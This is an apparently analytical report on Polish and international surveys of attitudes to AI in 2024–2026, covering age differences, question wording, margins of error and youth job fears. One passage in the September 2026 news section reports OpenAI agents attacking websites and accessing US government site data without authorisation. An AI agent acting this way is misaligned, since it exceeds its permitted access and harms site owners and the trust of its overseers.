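| | More benefits | More threats | Net balance |
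|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in daily life | 40% | 27% | +13 |
| Do not use it | 15% | 45% | −30 |

Some of this gap must exist because people who distrust AI avoid it, so starting to use AI won't necessarily make someone an optimist. Users were also slightly more likely than non-users to take a side (67% compared with 60%). Even if every respondent had become a user and answered as the existing users did, the middle group would have shrunk by only about 5 points, so wider use alone is unlikely to explain the 9-point fall between ARC's two waves.

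The age pattern in these earlier surveys is the reverse of the one ARC reported in 2026. In the CBOS survey, 35% of people aged 18 to 24 and 34% of those aged 25 to 34 expected more benefits than threats, against 24% overall. In August 2025 Zymetria still found Generation Z, roughly people born from the late 1990s onwards, among the most enthusiastic. Baran found that people aged 55 and over were more likely than others to feel fear at the words "artificial intelligence", but also curiosity. But 53% of the school and university students in the CBOS sample expected more threats than benefits, so young Poles may already have been more divided than their elders, with fewer of them in the middle.

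The young were also the most worried about work. Among those aged 18 to 24, 41% mentioned problems in the labour market, as did 39% of those aged 25 to 34, compared with 27% overall. Among working people who knew the term, 26% thought AI might replace their own job within a few years. The figure was 48% for those aged 18 to 24, though this probably rests on a few dozen people. Far more people expected harm to the country as a whole, with 74% telling CBOS that AI would increase unemployment and only 18% disagreeing.

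But when CBOS asked about benefits, 37% of those aged 25 to 34 named improvements to work, such as greater speed or machines taking over dull and dangerous tasks, compared with 25% of all who knew the term. In 2024, young Poles worried more about jobs than older Poles did, but they were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. If fear for jobs made them the more negative group by October 2026, as Czarnecki's explanation implies, that fear must have grown or come to matter more in their overall judgement.

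## Pew's 37-country survey and the question of age

On 17 September 2026, less than a month before ARC's results appeared, Pew Research Center published Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), which reports a survey of 37 countries. Young Poles in the survey were less worried about AI than older ones.

The answers from outside the United States almost certainly come from Pew Research Center's spring survey, in which it questioned 42,151 people in 36 countries, including Poland, between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Pew surveyed Americans separately, through its own panel.

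The Polish interviews from 2025 give a good idea of the method. According to Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025), interviewers dialled random mobile numbers, tried each up to five times, and interviewed the person who answered if the phone was theirs and they were at least 18. They completed 1,002 interviews between 18 February and 11 April. Pew interviewed Poles by telephone again in 2026, according to its *Topline questionnaire* (2026), so the two years' results are comparable. The calculations below assume that the 2026 Polish sample was about as large as the 2025 one.

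The Polish results for 2026 come from Michał Duszczyk's Rzeczpospolita article about the study. Duszczyk also repeats several figures for 2025, which match those in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew's report on the earlier survey. His figure for Americans who expect fewer jobs, 71%, also matches Pew's. These matches are a good reason to trust the new Polish numbers.

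### Gloomy about jobs, but not about the economy

Of the Poles in the survey, 59% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, 2% expect more jobs, 25% expect no real change and 14% are unsure. The medians for all the countries are 46% for fewer jobs and 13% for more. In South Korea and Australia, 76% expect fewer jobs, compared with 55% in Italy and 51% in Germany. If the samples were like those of 2025, the margin of error is about 6 points when comparing Poland with Italy and 5 when comparing it with Germany. Poles are therefore probably more pessimistic than Germans, but may be no more pessimistic than Italians.

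Duszczyk writes that 59% of Poles expect a "significant" loss of jobs. In the American version of the question, the answer is "fewer jobs", so people who expect a slight decline choose it along with people who expect mass unemployment. When CBOS asked in 2024 whether AI would increase unemployment, 74% said yes, but Pew also offers "no difference" and "not sure", which probably attract some people who would otherwise choose the pessimistic answer.

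Poles are less sure about inequality, with 38% expecting AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, 37% expecting little change, and 2% expecting the gap to narrow. The median share expecting a wider gap is 28%.

General economic gloom does not explain these answers. In Pew's telephone surveys, the share of Poles who called the country's economic situation good rose from 50% in 2025 to 58% in 2026, and the share who called it bad fell from 49% to 39%. Over the same year, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% to 45%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%. Both changes in views of AI exceed their margins of error (5.3 and 3.6 points).

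Duszczyk points out that only Sweden had a larger rise in concern, at 9 points. Samples of this size are too small to distinguish a rise of 9 points from one of 8 or 5, so Poland's exact rank means little.

The concerned now outnumber the excited by 35 points, whereas positive answers led by 5 points in ARC's survey. "Excited" is a more demanding word than "positive", and a survey for the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO) suggests how much this matters. Between 17 November and 8 December 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,935 Poles, recruited by quota from an online panel, whether they had positive or negative expectations of the use of AI in everyday life. On a seven-point scale, 41% gave a positive answer, 27% gave a negative one, and 33% chose the middle.

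Positive expectations led by 14 points in a survey taken between two Pew surveys in which concern led by 22 points and then by 35. Both organisations asked about AI in everyday life. The online panel probably accounts for some of the difference, but the wording of the questions must explain much of a gap this large.

International headlines can conflict in the same way. Five days after Pew's gloomy release, the polling company Gallup reported in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries. Gallup did find high levels of worry in Western countries.

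### How much the young have changed

In 2025, 24% of Poles aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 35% of those aged 35 to 49 and 44% of those aged 50 and over. A year later, the share in the youngest group had risen 13 points to 37%, still below the national figure of 45%.

Whether chance could produce a rise of 13 points depends on how many young people Pew reached. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026), people aged 18 to 34 make up 247 of 1,036 Polish adults after weighting, or 24%. The same share of Pew's 2025 sample would be about 240 people. For two random samples of 240, the margin of error on the change is

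1.96 × √((0.24 × 0.76 + 0.37 × 0.63)/240) = 0.082

or about 8 points. Pew puts the design effect, the factor by which its sampling and weighting increase the variance of a result, at 1.55 for Poland in 2025. Multiplying the margin by the square root of 1.55 gives 10.2 points. The rise exceeds even that, so young Poles almost certainly did become more concerned, although the true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 23 points.

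Pew may have reached fewer than 240 young respondents. YouGov had only 198 people of that age before weighting. But the rise would still be outside its margin of error as long as Pew had at least about 150 young respondents in each year.

If young people are 24% of adults and 37% of them are concerned, about 47.5% of older adults must be concerned for the national figure to be 45%. The same calculation gives about 41% for 2025.

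| More concerned than excited | 2025 | 2026 | Change (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 45% | +8 | 5.3 |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 24% | 37% | +13 | 10.2 |
| Aged 35 and over (calculated) | about 41% | about 47.5% | about +6.5 | 6.2 |

The young showed the largest increase, which Duszczyk calls the most dramatic change in the Polish results. But the data cannot show that they changed faster than older people, because the two increases differ by about 6.5 points and the margin of error on that difference is about 12. The older group also contributed more to the national rise because it is three times as large, with the young accounting for about 3 of the 8 points.

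In 2026 the young were still about 10 points less concerned than people aged 35 and over, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the difference is probably real but could be small. Refusals to answer are unlikely to have created it. Poushter and colleagues note that Poles aged 50 and over were less likely than the young to answer the concern question in 2025. About 6% of the whole sample gave no answer. If all of them were 50 or over, excluding them would raise the concerned share of that age group from 44% to about 50% and widen the gap between young and old.

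The Polish increase is part of a wider change. *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026) reports the Hungarian results of the same Pew study. Concern rose in Hungary too, and half of Hungarians expect AI to eliminate jobs. Worry is also growing among young people in many of the surveyed countries.

Duszczyk's explanation is that everyday contact with AI tools has shown young Poles that their careers are less safe than they thought. The article supports this with the share of people who know a lot about AI, which is 60% among those aged 18 to 34 and 25% among those aged 50 and over. But Poushter and colleagues had already found 59% among the young in 2025, so young people's awareness hardly changed in the year when their concern jumped. Most of the national increase in awareness, from 34% to 41%, must have come from people aged 35 to 49, where the figures imply a rise from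 37% to about 53%.

People who know more about AI also tend to be less concerned about it. In 2026, 51% of Poles who knew nothing about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 35% of those who knew a lot. Duszczyk could still be right, because having heard a lot about AI is different from using it at work every day. Young people who had long known about AI may have started to use it more seriously. The survey results in the article do not test this explanation.

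### Why ARC found the opposite

Young Poles were more negative than older Poles in ARC's survey but less worried in Pew's. These results do not flatly contradict each other, because ARC asked about AI's effects and Pew asked about feelings, but the difference still needs some explanation.

The difference between the questions explains more than any other factor. In Pew's own Polish data, young people are less concerned about AI but significantly more likely than people aged 50 and over to expect it to widen inequality. The same people answered both questions in the same telephone call, so differences in sampling cannot be the reason. Duszczyk lists Poland, the United States, Australia, Canada and Singapore as the only countries where the young are more likely to expect inequality to grow, while in most of western and southern Europe older people are. Some of the Polish difference may arise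 because older people more often say they do not know, which lowers their share for every other answer. Still, the inequality question is closer to ARC's than the concern question is, because it is about an effect on the country.

American data allow a better comparison, because Pew has asked Americans about both their feelings toward AI and its overall impact. In February 2026 it asked whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. The negative shares in the table come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The shares for concern come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The concern figure for people aged 50 and over is the midpoint of the figures for two narrower age groups.

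| Age | More concerned than excited, June 2025 | Impact on society negative, February 2026 | More concerned than excited, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 47% | 48% | 55% |
| 30 to 49 | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| 50 and over | about 54% | 37% | about 53% |

On the impact question, young Americans are 11 points more negative than people aged 50 and over. On the concern question, they were 7 points *less* concerned than the older group in 2025 and about 2 points more concerned in 2026. Young people's answers relative to older people's therefore shift by roughly 9 to 18 points between the two questions. Older Americans seem to feel uneasy about AI without being convinced that it will harm society, while many young Americans seem convinced that it will, without feeling uneasy.

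If the same were true of Poles, the change of question would be enough to close or reverse the 10-point gap in Pew's results. This is only a rough guide, since Americans are more worried about AI than Poles and the age groups differ slightly.

CEDMO's survey provides some evidence against the explanation. Its question about positive and negative expectations resembles ARC's, but people aged 15 to 34 were more likely to give a positive answer, and those over 55 a negative one. However, that result combines nine countries (Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, France, Germany, Estonia and Finland). Poles were only 12% of the 16,422 respondents, so young Poles could have answered differently without changing the overall pattern. CEDMO also asked about everyday life, where the young probably see the most benefit, whereas ARC apparently asked about AI's effects in general.

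Asking about everyday life rather than society may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. Pew also asked Americans how AI would affect them personally, and the young were again the most negative, with 37% expecting a negative impact, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over.

#### The age limit and the online panel

ARC's older group apparently ended at 65, while Pew's has no upper limit. Leaving out the oldest people makes the older group look less worried, but not by enough to make it look less worried than the younger group. In 2025, Poles aged 35 to 49 were 11 points more concerned than the young, and nearly all of them would fall into ARC's older group.

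The 2026 figures suggest the same. People aged 65 and over make up about a third of Poles aged 35 and over. About 70% of this oldest group would have to be mainly concerned for people aged 35 to 64 to be no more concerned than the young. If a more plausible 55% were, the share among people aged 35 to 64 would be about 44%. That would be about 7 points higher than among the young, compared with a gap of about 10 points for everyone aged 35 and over.

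If ARC used an online panel, that probably also made its older respondents look less worried, and Pew's data allow a rough estimate of the effect. In 2025, 68% of Poles who were online almost constantly had heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of those who went online less often. Concern is about 16 points lower among people who know a lot about AI. If the share of such people were 15 points higher among older panel members than in their age group as a whole, the panel would understate the group's concern by two or three points, which is small but worth correcting for. CEDMO's sample came from an online panel and did not show ARC's age pattern.

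The presence of an interviewer could also affect answers. In Pew's two Polish surveys of 2024, one by telephone and one face to face, 53% called the state of the economy good. Both methods involve an interviewer, so the matching results are weak evidence of how the same people would answer on a web form.

#### Six more months of worry

ARC's survey is also more recent. If concern had kept rising at the same pace after the spring, about 44% of young Poles and 51% of older ones would have been mainly concerned by October. Older Poles would still have been more concerned, so the later date doesn't explain the reversal unless something happened in the summer that particularly affected the young.

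Young Americans quickly became almost as concerned about AI as the oldest Americans. In 2024, 39% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of those aged 65 and over. By June 2026, the share had risen to 55% in the younger group and was still 59% in the older one. Young Poles in 2026 are about as concerned as young Americans were in 2024. They may follow the same path, although one year of change is weak evidence for a forecast.

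No single explanation has to account for the whole difference. Removing the over-65s and allowing for the online panel would reduce the gap on the concern question from about 10 points to between 4 and 5. Even the smaller of the American shifts, 9 points, would then make the young more negative than their elders. ARC's age groups are also small, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. Young people could therefore worry somewhat less than their elders about AI in daily life but be more pessimistic about its effect on the country, which would be consistent with both surveys.

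### Whether fear for jobs is behind it

Pew's Polish results, as published in Rzeczpospolita, include no breakdown of job expectations by age, so the 59% who expect fewer jobs may be mostly young or mostly old. The results also do not directly show how many Poles fear for their own jobs. The more detailed American data only partly support the job explanation.

Among Americans under 30, the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share mainly concerned about AI rose from 39% to 55%. These increases are consistent with fear for jobs making young people more worried about AI. Younger workers in Europe seem to have similar fears, according to European Commission findings that Stan (2026) compared with Pew's American results in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*.

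But the pattern breaks down in the other age groups:

| Age (United States) | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Mainly concerned, 2024 | Mainly concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30 to 49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50 to 64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Americans aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses but the most likely to be mainly concerned. This makes sense if most of them have retired and worry about other things, such as fraud or a world they find harder to understand. Among those aged 50 to 64, concern fell by 9 points even though the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly. By 2026 the three groups under 65 had almost the same expectations about jobs, yet their concern ranged from 47% to 55%.

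People may agree that jobs will disappear but differ in how much they have to lose. A 25-year-old has about 40 years of work ahead, while a 60-year-old may hope to retire before AI can do their job. To test this, Pew would have to ask the same respondents how secure they feel at work and check whether those who feel less secure are more concerned about AI.

American adults under 30 also largely think AI will make it harder to connect with other people and to be creative, according to McClain and Park's summary of Pew's earlier work. Most of them use chatbots, but they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. Young Poles may feel the same way, since fading creativity came only five points behind lost jobs in ARC's survey.

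## The SW Research poll on AI as a threat to humanity

On 4 October 2026, nine days before ARC's results appeared, Rzeczpospolita published a poll in which 58.5% of Poles called AI a threat to humanity. In ARC's survey, 31% saw AI's effects as more negative than positive. The two results are compatible because the first question was about danger and the second was about the balance of good and bad effects.

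SW Research carried out the poll for rp.pl, the newspaper's website. Rzeczpospolita gives the question in indirect speech: whether, in the respondents' opinion, artificial intelligence poses a threat to humanity. The published answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes | 58.5% |
| No | 24.7% |
| No opinion | 16.7% |

SW Research surveyed 800 internet users over 18 from its own online panel on 29 and 30 September. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 58.5% "yes" share is 3.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the majority. The panel could still differ from the country, but it would have to overstate the "yes" share by 8.5 points for the majority to disappear. People who are offline are probably warier of AI, so the panel may well understate that share instead.

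The article's headline says that a clear majority of Poles "fear" AI, although SW Research, like ARC, did not ask about fear.

### Results by age and town size

Dorota Cywińska, a senior project manager at SW Research, told Rzeczpospolita that people aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to see a threat (65%), as were residents of towns with up to 20,000 inhabitants (62%). The newspaper gives no figures for other age groups or town sizes, or by sex or education. In the nine-country survey described earlier, CEDMO (2026) found that men more often had positive expectations of AI in everyday life and women more often had negative ones, so a difference between the sexes would not be surprising in this poll.

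The higher result for ages 25 to 34 may be due to chance. Judging by the YouGov and CBOS samples, this group makes up about 16% of Polish adults, or roughly 130 of the 800 respondents. For the overall figure to be 58.5%, about 57% of the other respondents must have said yes. The difference between the two groups is 8 points, with a margin of error of 9 points.

Cywińska also singled out this group because its share was the highest. If SW Research compared five age groups of 160 people each, and opinion was the same in all of them, chance alone would typically put the highest group about 4.5 points above the average. This group was 6.5 points above, which is not much more.

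Still, the result points in the same direction as ARC's. Poles aged 18 to 34 as a whole would be no more likely than average to see a threat only if the share among those aged 18 to 24 were about 45% or lower. That is possible, but it would be a steep drop from the 65% among those aged 25 to 34. The poll is therefore weak evidence that young Poles are somewhat gloomier than their elders about what AI means for humanity, even though Pew found them less concerned about AI in daily life.

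The figure for small towns is even weaker evidence. If as many as 200 respondents lived in such towns, which is probably an overestimate, they would differ from the rest by about 5 points, with a margin of error of 8 points.

Other media repeated the poll within hours. Cygan (2026), in *Czy Polacy obawiają się sztucznej inteligencji?*, gave the figures correctly in the weekly Do Rzeczy. *Młodzi Polacy coraz bardziej świadomi ws. AI. Większość dostrzega poważne zagrożenia* (2026), on the Catholic site PCh24.pl, wrongly attributes the 58.5% to a survey of people aged 25 to 34 only, when the figure is for all adults. The article's opening also replaces *ludzkość* (humankind), the word SW Research used, with *człowieczeństwo* (the quality of being human). Both words translate as "humanity" in English, but a person could easily think that AI endangers one and not the other.

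### The news in September 2026

Rzeczpospolita journalist Artur Bartkiewicz opened the article by citing the share prospectus of Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, which warns of "catastrophic or existential" risks to humanity. The Financial Times reported the warning on 29 September, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns of 'existential' AI risks in IPO filing* (2026). SW Research began its interviews that day, so some respondents probably answered before hearing of the warning. On 26 October, Mills (2026) described the warnings directly from the filing in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

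Geekweek Interia's *OpenAI i Anthropic dają po hamulcach. Razem chcą przekonać Trumpa* (2026) covered the story the same day, along with the news that OpenAI was withholding a new model because it did not meet the company's safety requirements.

By then Poles had seen three weeks of similar stories. Jacob Coxon, a British mathematician who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in early September and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. On 9 September Interia Biznes, the business site of the Polish portal Interia, ran *Ryzyko zagłady ludzkości?* (2026) ("A risk of humanity's annihilation?"), about AI company employees who warned of extinction within a decade. Two weeks later the weekly Polityka printed *Czy AI nas zabije?* ("Will AI kill us?"), in which Czarnecka (2026) interviewed the computer scientist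 Piotr Sankowski and also asked about the media noise around AI. Two days before the poll began, Rzeczpospolita itself released a podcast on whether AI would end our civilisation, *AI zmienia człowieka na zawsze. Czy cywilizacja, jaką znamy, właśnie się kończy?* (2026).

Nolan (2026) also wrote on 24 September, in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, that researchers had found undisclosed attacks by OpenAI's agents on targets including Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. The next day OpenAI disclosed unexpected interactions between its agents and US government websites, but said it had found no access to non-public data at the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). Adam Czarnecki of ARC later attributed serious concern about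 AI to reports of this kind.

Pope Leo XIV also commented on AI that week, but his post on X appeared on Saturday 3 October, three days after the interviews ended, which was too late to affect the poll. The post said that algorithms lack the spark of humanity and that the Church wanted to renew its alliance with artists. An earlier papal encyclical could have influenced respondents, since Rzeczpospolita's *Scenariusz rodem z „Terminatora”. Eksperci ostrzegają przed niekontrolowaną AI* (2026) shows that it was already part of the Polish debate about AI in June.

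Some observers distrusted the companies' warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what the companies had to gain from them, and PCh24.pl mentions experts who suspect large technology firms of wanting laws that would cement their monopolies. A Pole who shares this suspicion could still have answered yes because they see the companies' power as the threat.

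This news may well have raised the "yes" share, but SW Research would need answers to the same question from before September to measure by how much. Pew had already found concern rising in Poland by the spring, so a good part of the unease is older than the September headlines. If ARC's interviews fell in the same weeks, optimists at least matched pessimists on the balance question despite the news.

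### How the 58.5% fits with the 31%

A driver can call cars dangerous and still think that they do more good than harm. The same holds for AI. Each combination of answers to the two questions fits a view that somebody could sensibly hold:

| Is AI a threat to humanity? | Effects on balance | A view that fits both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | More positive | AI helps most people, but there is a small chance of catastrophe |
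| Yes | More negative | AI is already doing harm and could do much worse |
| No | More positive | AI is a useful tool that people can control |
| No | More negative | AI costs jobs and spoils schooling, but humankind will survive it |

The first combination is hard to defend only if a respondent thinks a catastrophe is *likely* and counts it among AI's effects. Even then, they might answer "more positive" if they took ARC's question to be about effects so far.

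The two polls could be consistent even if no optimists saw AI as a threat. Suppose both companies had questioned the same people, and everyone who told ARC "more negative" also called AI a threat. They would account for 31 of the 58.5 points, and the remaining 27.5 could all come from ARC's middle group, which was 33% of the sample. It is much more likely, though, that some came from the optimists. The next table shows one of many ways to divide 100 Poles that would match both results to within half a point.

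| | Threat | Not a threat | No opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More positive | 12 | 19 | 5 | 36 |
| Middle group | 18 | 5 | 10 | 33 |
| More negative | 28 | 1 | 2 | 31 |
| Total | 58 | 25 | 17 | 100 |

In this invented example, a third of the optimists call AI a threat. The two polls' results are also consistent with none or all of them doing so.

Surveys that ask the same people several questions confirm that some hold mixed views. Pollster's *Polacy i AI* (2026) found that 52% of Poles feel uneasy about the development of AI and 56% agree that it is a great achievement of humanity. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% must hold both views. If the two answers were independent, about 29% would hold both (0.52 × 0.56). Uneasy people are probably less inclined to praise AI, so the true figure is likely to be between 8% and 29%. The minimum overlap is higher among the French in the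 CEDMO survey, where 61% were impressed by AI's capabilities and 62% found it sinister, so at least 23% did both.

People can worry about AI without rejecting it. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but Americans want to slow development rather than stop it.

The 2024 CBOS survey is the best Polish comparison because its answers separate people who see threats from people who think threats will outweigh benefits. In that survey, 38% expected more threats than benefits and another 29% expected both, so 67% saw threats. The 29-point difference between the 67% and the 38% is close to the gap between the SW Research and ARC results. The match is partly luck, since CBOS asked about threats in general and did so two years earlier, but the CBOS result shows that a gap of this size can arise within a single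 sample.

### How much the question form could add

The tendency to agree with a pollster's statement probably raised the "yes" share somewhat. A simple model gives an idea of how strong this tendency would have to be. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents say yes regardless of the content, and that a share *t* of the others really see a threat. Then

a + (1 − a) × t = 0.585

| Say yes regardless (a) | Others who see a threat (t) |
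|---|---|
| 0% | 58.5% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 17% | 50% |
| 40% | 31% |

The majority among the other respondents would disappear only if about one in six agreed automatically. Bringing the share down to ARC's 31% would take two in five, which is hard to believe in a web survey, especially as more than 40% of the respondents did not say yes. The tendency to agree may account for a few points of the gap, but not most of it.

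The breadth of the question probably matters more. As PCh24.pl points out, the poll does not specify how AI would threaten humanity. One respondent may have thought of an AI that escapes control, another of unemployment, and a third of children no longer learning to think for themselves. In the 2024 CBOS survey, more than twice as many people mentioned the labour market and inequality as mentioned loss of control over AI. Loss of control would presumably come up more often after September 2026. Even so, the 58.5% does not measure how many Poles expect AI to wipe out humankind.

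The answer options also don't distinguish degrees of threat, so someone who sees a slight threat and someone who expects the worst both have to say yes. In the 2025 Ariadna survey, fewer than a quarter of those who saw more threats than benefits said "definitely". If the people who said yes to SW Research held their view just as weakly, many of them would have chosen an answer like "to some extent" had it been available.

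### Two samples, two sets of people

SW Research set no upper age limit, while ARC probably stopped at 65, but this difference can explain very little of the gap. The highest share of yes answers in any SW Research age group was 65%, among those aged 25 to 34. If SW Research treated people over 65 as a separate group, at most 65% of them said yes. Even if they reached that maximum and made up a quarter of the weighted sample, about 56% of younger respondents would still have said yes.

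Differences between the panels are harder to judge. One company's panel may contain more people who use AI at work or follow the news closely, and readers cannot check this from the published results. ARC's respondents may also have answered before the worst of the September headlines.

No respondent is known to have answered both questions, so the polls cannot be used to determine how many optimists see a threat. They also cannot be used to determine whether the people aged 25 to 34 who worry about humanity resemble the young people who told ARC that AI's effects are more negative, or whether either group is thinking about jobs.

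A single survey that asked both questions could show what share of optimists also call AI a threat. A sample of 1,000 would include about 360 optimists, enough to estimate that share with a margin of error of about 5 points. The pollster should vary the order of the two questions. It would also help to ask half the sample whether AI is a threat to humanity and the other half whether humanity is safe from AI. In SW Research's poll, about 25% rejected the idea of a threat. If far more than that said humanity is safe, many respondents would be agreeing with whichever version they were given.

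## The OLX survey of young workers and the evidence on jobs

In October 2026 SW Research asked 1,500 young people in five countries how AI might affect their careers. Among the Poles, aged 18 to 29, only 5% were not worried about their professional future, the lowest share among the five countries. The job site OLX Praca commissioned the survey and presented it at its own conference in Warsaw, and Rzeczpospolita reported the results on 2 November.

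SW Research questioned 300 residents of large cities in each country. Finance.ua's *Чи хвилює українську молодь вплив ШІ на професійне майбутнє*, an article for Ukrainian readers, has the most detail on how worried they were:

| Country | Strongly worried | Moderately worried | Both together | Named AI and automation as a main career threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 37% | 36% | 73% | 30% |
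| France | 36% | 25% | 61% | 22% |
| Germany | 31% | 25% | 56% | 26% |
| Romania | 29% | 27% | 56% | 25% |
| Ukraine | about 20% | 32% | about 52% | about 21% |

For a random sample of 300, the margin of error is 5.7 points on a share near 50%, 5.2 points on 30% and 2.5 points on 5%. For a comparison between two countries, it is 7 to 8 points, so young Poles are not clearly more likely than the French or the Germans to be strongly worried. But fewer young Poles are calm, and the share who are strongly or moderately worried is 12 points higher in Poland than in France, which is well outside the margin.

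Interia Biznes' *To jest największa obawa młodych Polaków. Boją się, że mogą stracić pracę* calls Poland's 30% the highest result in Europe, but SW Research surveyed only five countries, and the gap between Poland and Germany is within the margin of error. Interia Biznes also describes the 30% as people who fear losing their jobs to AI. The answer they chose was the development of AI and the automation of tasks, which someone who expects lower pay or a longer search for a first job could also have chosen.

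AI's first place among the Polish worries is just as uncertain. AI was named by 30%, inflation and living costs by 26%, the geopolitical situation by 25% and competition for jobs by 23%. These shares add up to 104%, so respondents could name more than one threat. Franklin's formula gives a margin of up to 8.5 points on AI's four-point lead over living costs. The margin would fall below four points only if more than four in five of those who named living costs had also named AI. Young Poles in large cities probably worry about AI roughly as much as they worry about prices.

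### Skilled but unprepared

Of the young Poles, 76% rated their AI skills as good or very good, but only 36% felt prepared for the changes AI is bringing to the labour market, including 8% who felt definitely prepared. This 40-point gap, highlighted in the survey report, is the largest of the five countries, and Ukraine's is the smallest, at 18 points.

The comparison is weaker evidence about Poland than it seems. In Ukraine, 57% rated their skills highly, so about 39% must have felt prepared, almost the same as in Poland. The gap between skills and preparedness is wider in Poland because Poles rate their skills more highly. Workers can also reasonably feel skilled but unprepared, because being good with a chatbot is little protection if employers need fewer beginners.

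Nearly all the young Poles (93%) use AI at least several times a month, and almost half use it daily. By comparison, about half of Poles aged 35 to 44 in CBOS's random sample use generative AI. Only 33% of the young Poles with jobs use AI at work every day, the lowest share of the five. Rzeczpospolita suggests this may be why so few feel prepared. The Ukrainian results are evidence against that explanation, since 47% of young Ukrainians with jobs use AI at work every day and they feel hardly any better prepared.

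### What a job site's survey can show

OLX Praca has a commercial interest in this subject. In June, *Stres rekrutacyjny, CV i sztuczna inteligencja* (Perzyński, 2026) presented the company's new AI tools for job seekers as its response to the stress of changing jobs and the fear of AI. A month later, the headline of Spider's Web's *Młodzi na rynku pracy obawiają się AI bardziej niż inni* (2026) also said that OLX had a way of dealing with the problem. A sponsor chooses the questions and which results to publicise, though it has little influence over how people answer a neutral question.

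The sample is a more serious limitation. Large cities have more office and technology jobs than small towns, and more students preparing for them, so young people there have more reason to think about AI. A 22-year-old electrician in a small town might have answered differently.

The SW Research survey also included nobody over 29, but an earlier one did include older workers. In February 2026, SW Research interviewed 626 office workers, from junior specialists to senior managers, for a report by OLX Praca (2026). That survey is probably the source of the widely repeated figure that one in three junior specialists expects AI to harm their career. According to WBJ, they fear being replaced, and they also fear that the simple tasks from which graduates usually gain experience will disappear.

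### Weak market or AI?

ARC's explanation for its age pattern was that young people entering the labour market may already feel the effects of AI there. A graduate who sends a hundred applications and hears nothing back cannot know whether AI now does the work or whether companies are simply hiring less. Economists try to separate the two by comparing occupations. A weak economy reduces hiring in most jobs, while AI should mainly reduce it in "exposed" jobs, meaning those with many tasks that AI can do:

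effect of AI ≈ change in exposed jobs − change in other jobs

Suppose hiring of beginners fell by 30% in programming and customer service, which are exposed to AI, and by 20% elsewhere. AI could then account for about 10 percentage points of the fall in the exposed jobs, and the weak job market for the rest. This comparison can mislead if something else affected the exposed jobs at the same time, such as the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring.

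Most of the Polish evidence is cruder. OLX Praca counted 2 million applications for 10,000 job offers aimed at graduates, or 200 per offer, and some advertisements for remote customer service work drew more than a thousand CVs. This shows strong competition, but the number of applicants is unknown, since 40,000 graduates who each applied for 50 jobs would produce the same total. AI may have inflated the count, because a tool that drafts a CV in a minute makes it easy to apply for many jobs. Without the same ratio for earlier years, it is unclear whether competition has increased.

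Vacancies for juniors would be better evidence. Marta Jakowluk, director of human resources and transformation at OLX Group, said at the conference that there are fewer of them and that employers now expect more of candidates. Rzeczpospolita gives no figures for the decline. The job market as a whole does not look depressed. Companies placed 387,000 advertisements on Pracuj.pl, another job site, in the first half of 2026, according to its report *Specialist job market in the first half of 2026*, which also describes a visible recovery of investment in technology. However, Pracuj.pl had a record number of clients, and a site can gain advertisements by winning customers from competitors.

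PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) fits Jakowluk's description. In its analysis for Poland, PwC reports that "seniorised" entry-level jobs, apparently those that demand skills once expected of experienced staff, have grown by 35% since 2019 in occupations exposed to AI, while other entry-level jobs have declined. The figure may be global rather than specific to Poland. Generative AI also cannot have caused all of the change, because the period starts three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Still, this is the evidence most favourable to ARC's explanation, because it concerns beginners in exposed jobs.

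#### Unemployment and the end of the post-pandemic recovery

Official figures show a slightly weaker job market. Registered unemployment stood at 5.8% in August 2026, up 0.3 points in a year, according to eGospodarka.pl's *AI zabiera pracę juniorom?*, an article about a review by the Polish Agency for Enterprise Development (PARP). Labour offices had 909,500 registered unemployed people, 6.2% more than a year earlier, and received 10.1% fewer job offers. There were 20 registered unemployed people for each vacancy.

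These figures are poor evidence for or against an effect of AI on graduates. They cover all ages, so a sharp rise in unemployment among the young might not show. They also leave out many students looking for a first job, who do not register as unemployed. An ordinary slowdown could also cause the fall in offers of every kind, even without AI.

The PARP review uses data from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions. It attributes young people's greater difficulties mainly to the fading of the post-pandemic recovery and finds no clear sign that generative AI has worsened their position. Young people with a degree are doing better than before the pandemic. Technology and digital professions, some of them highly exposed to AI, have continued to gain importance.

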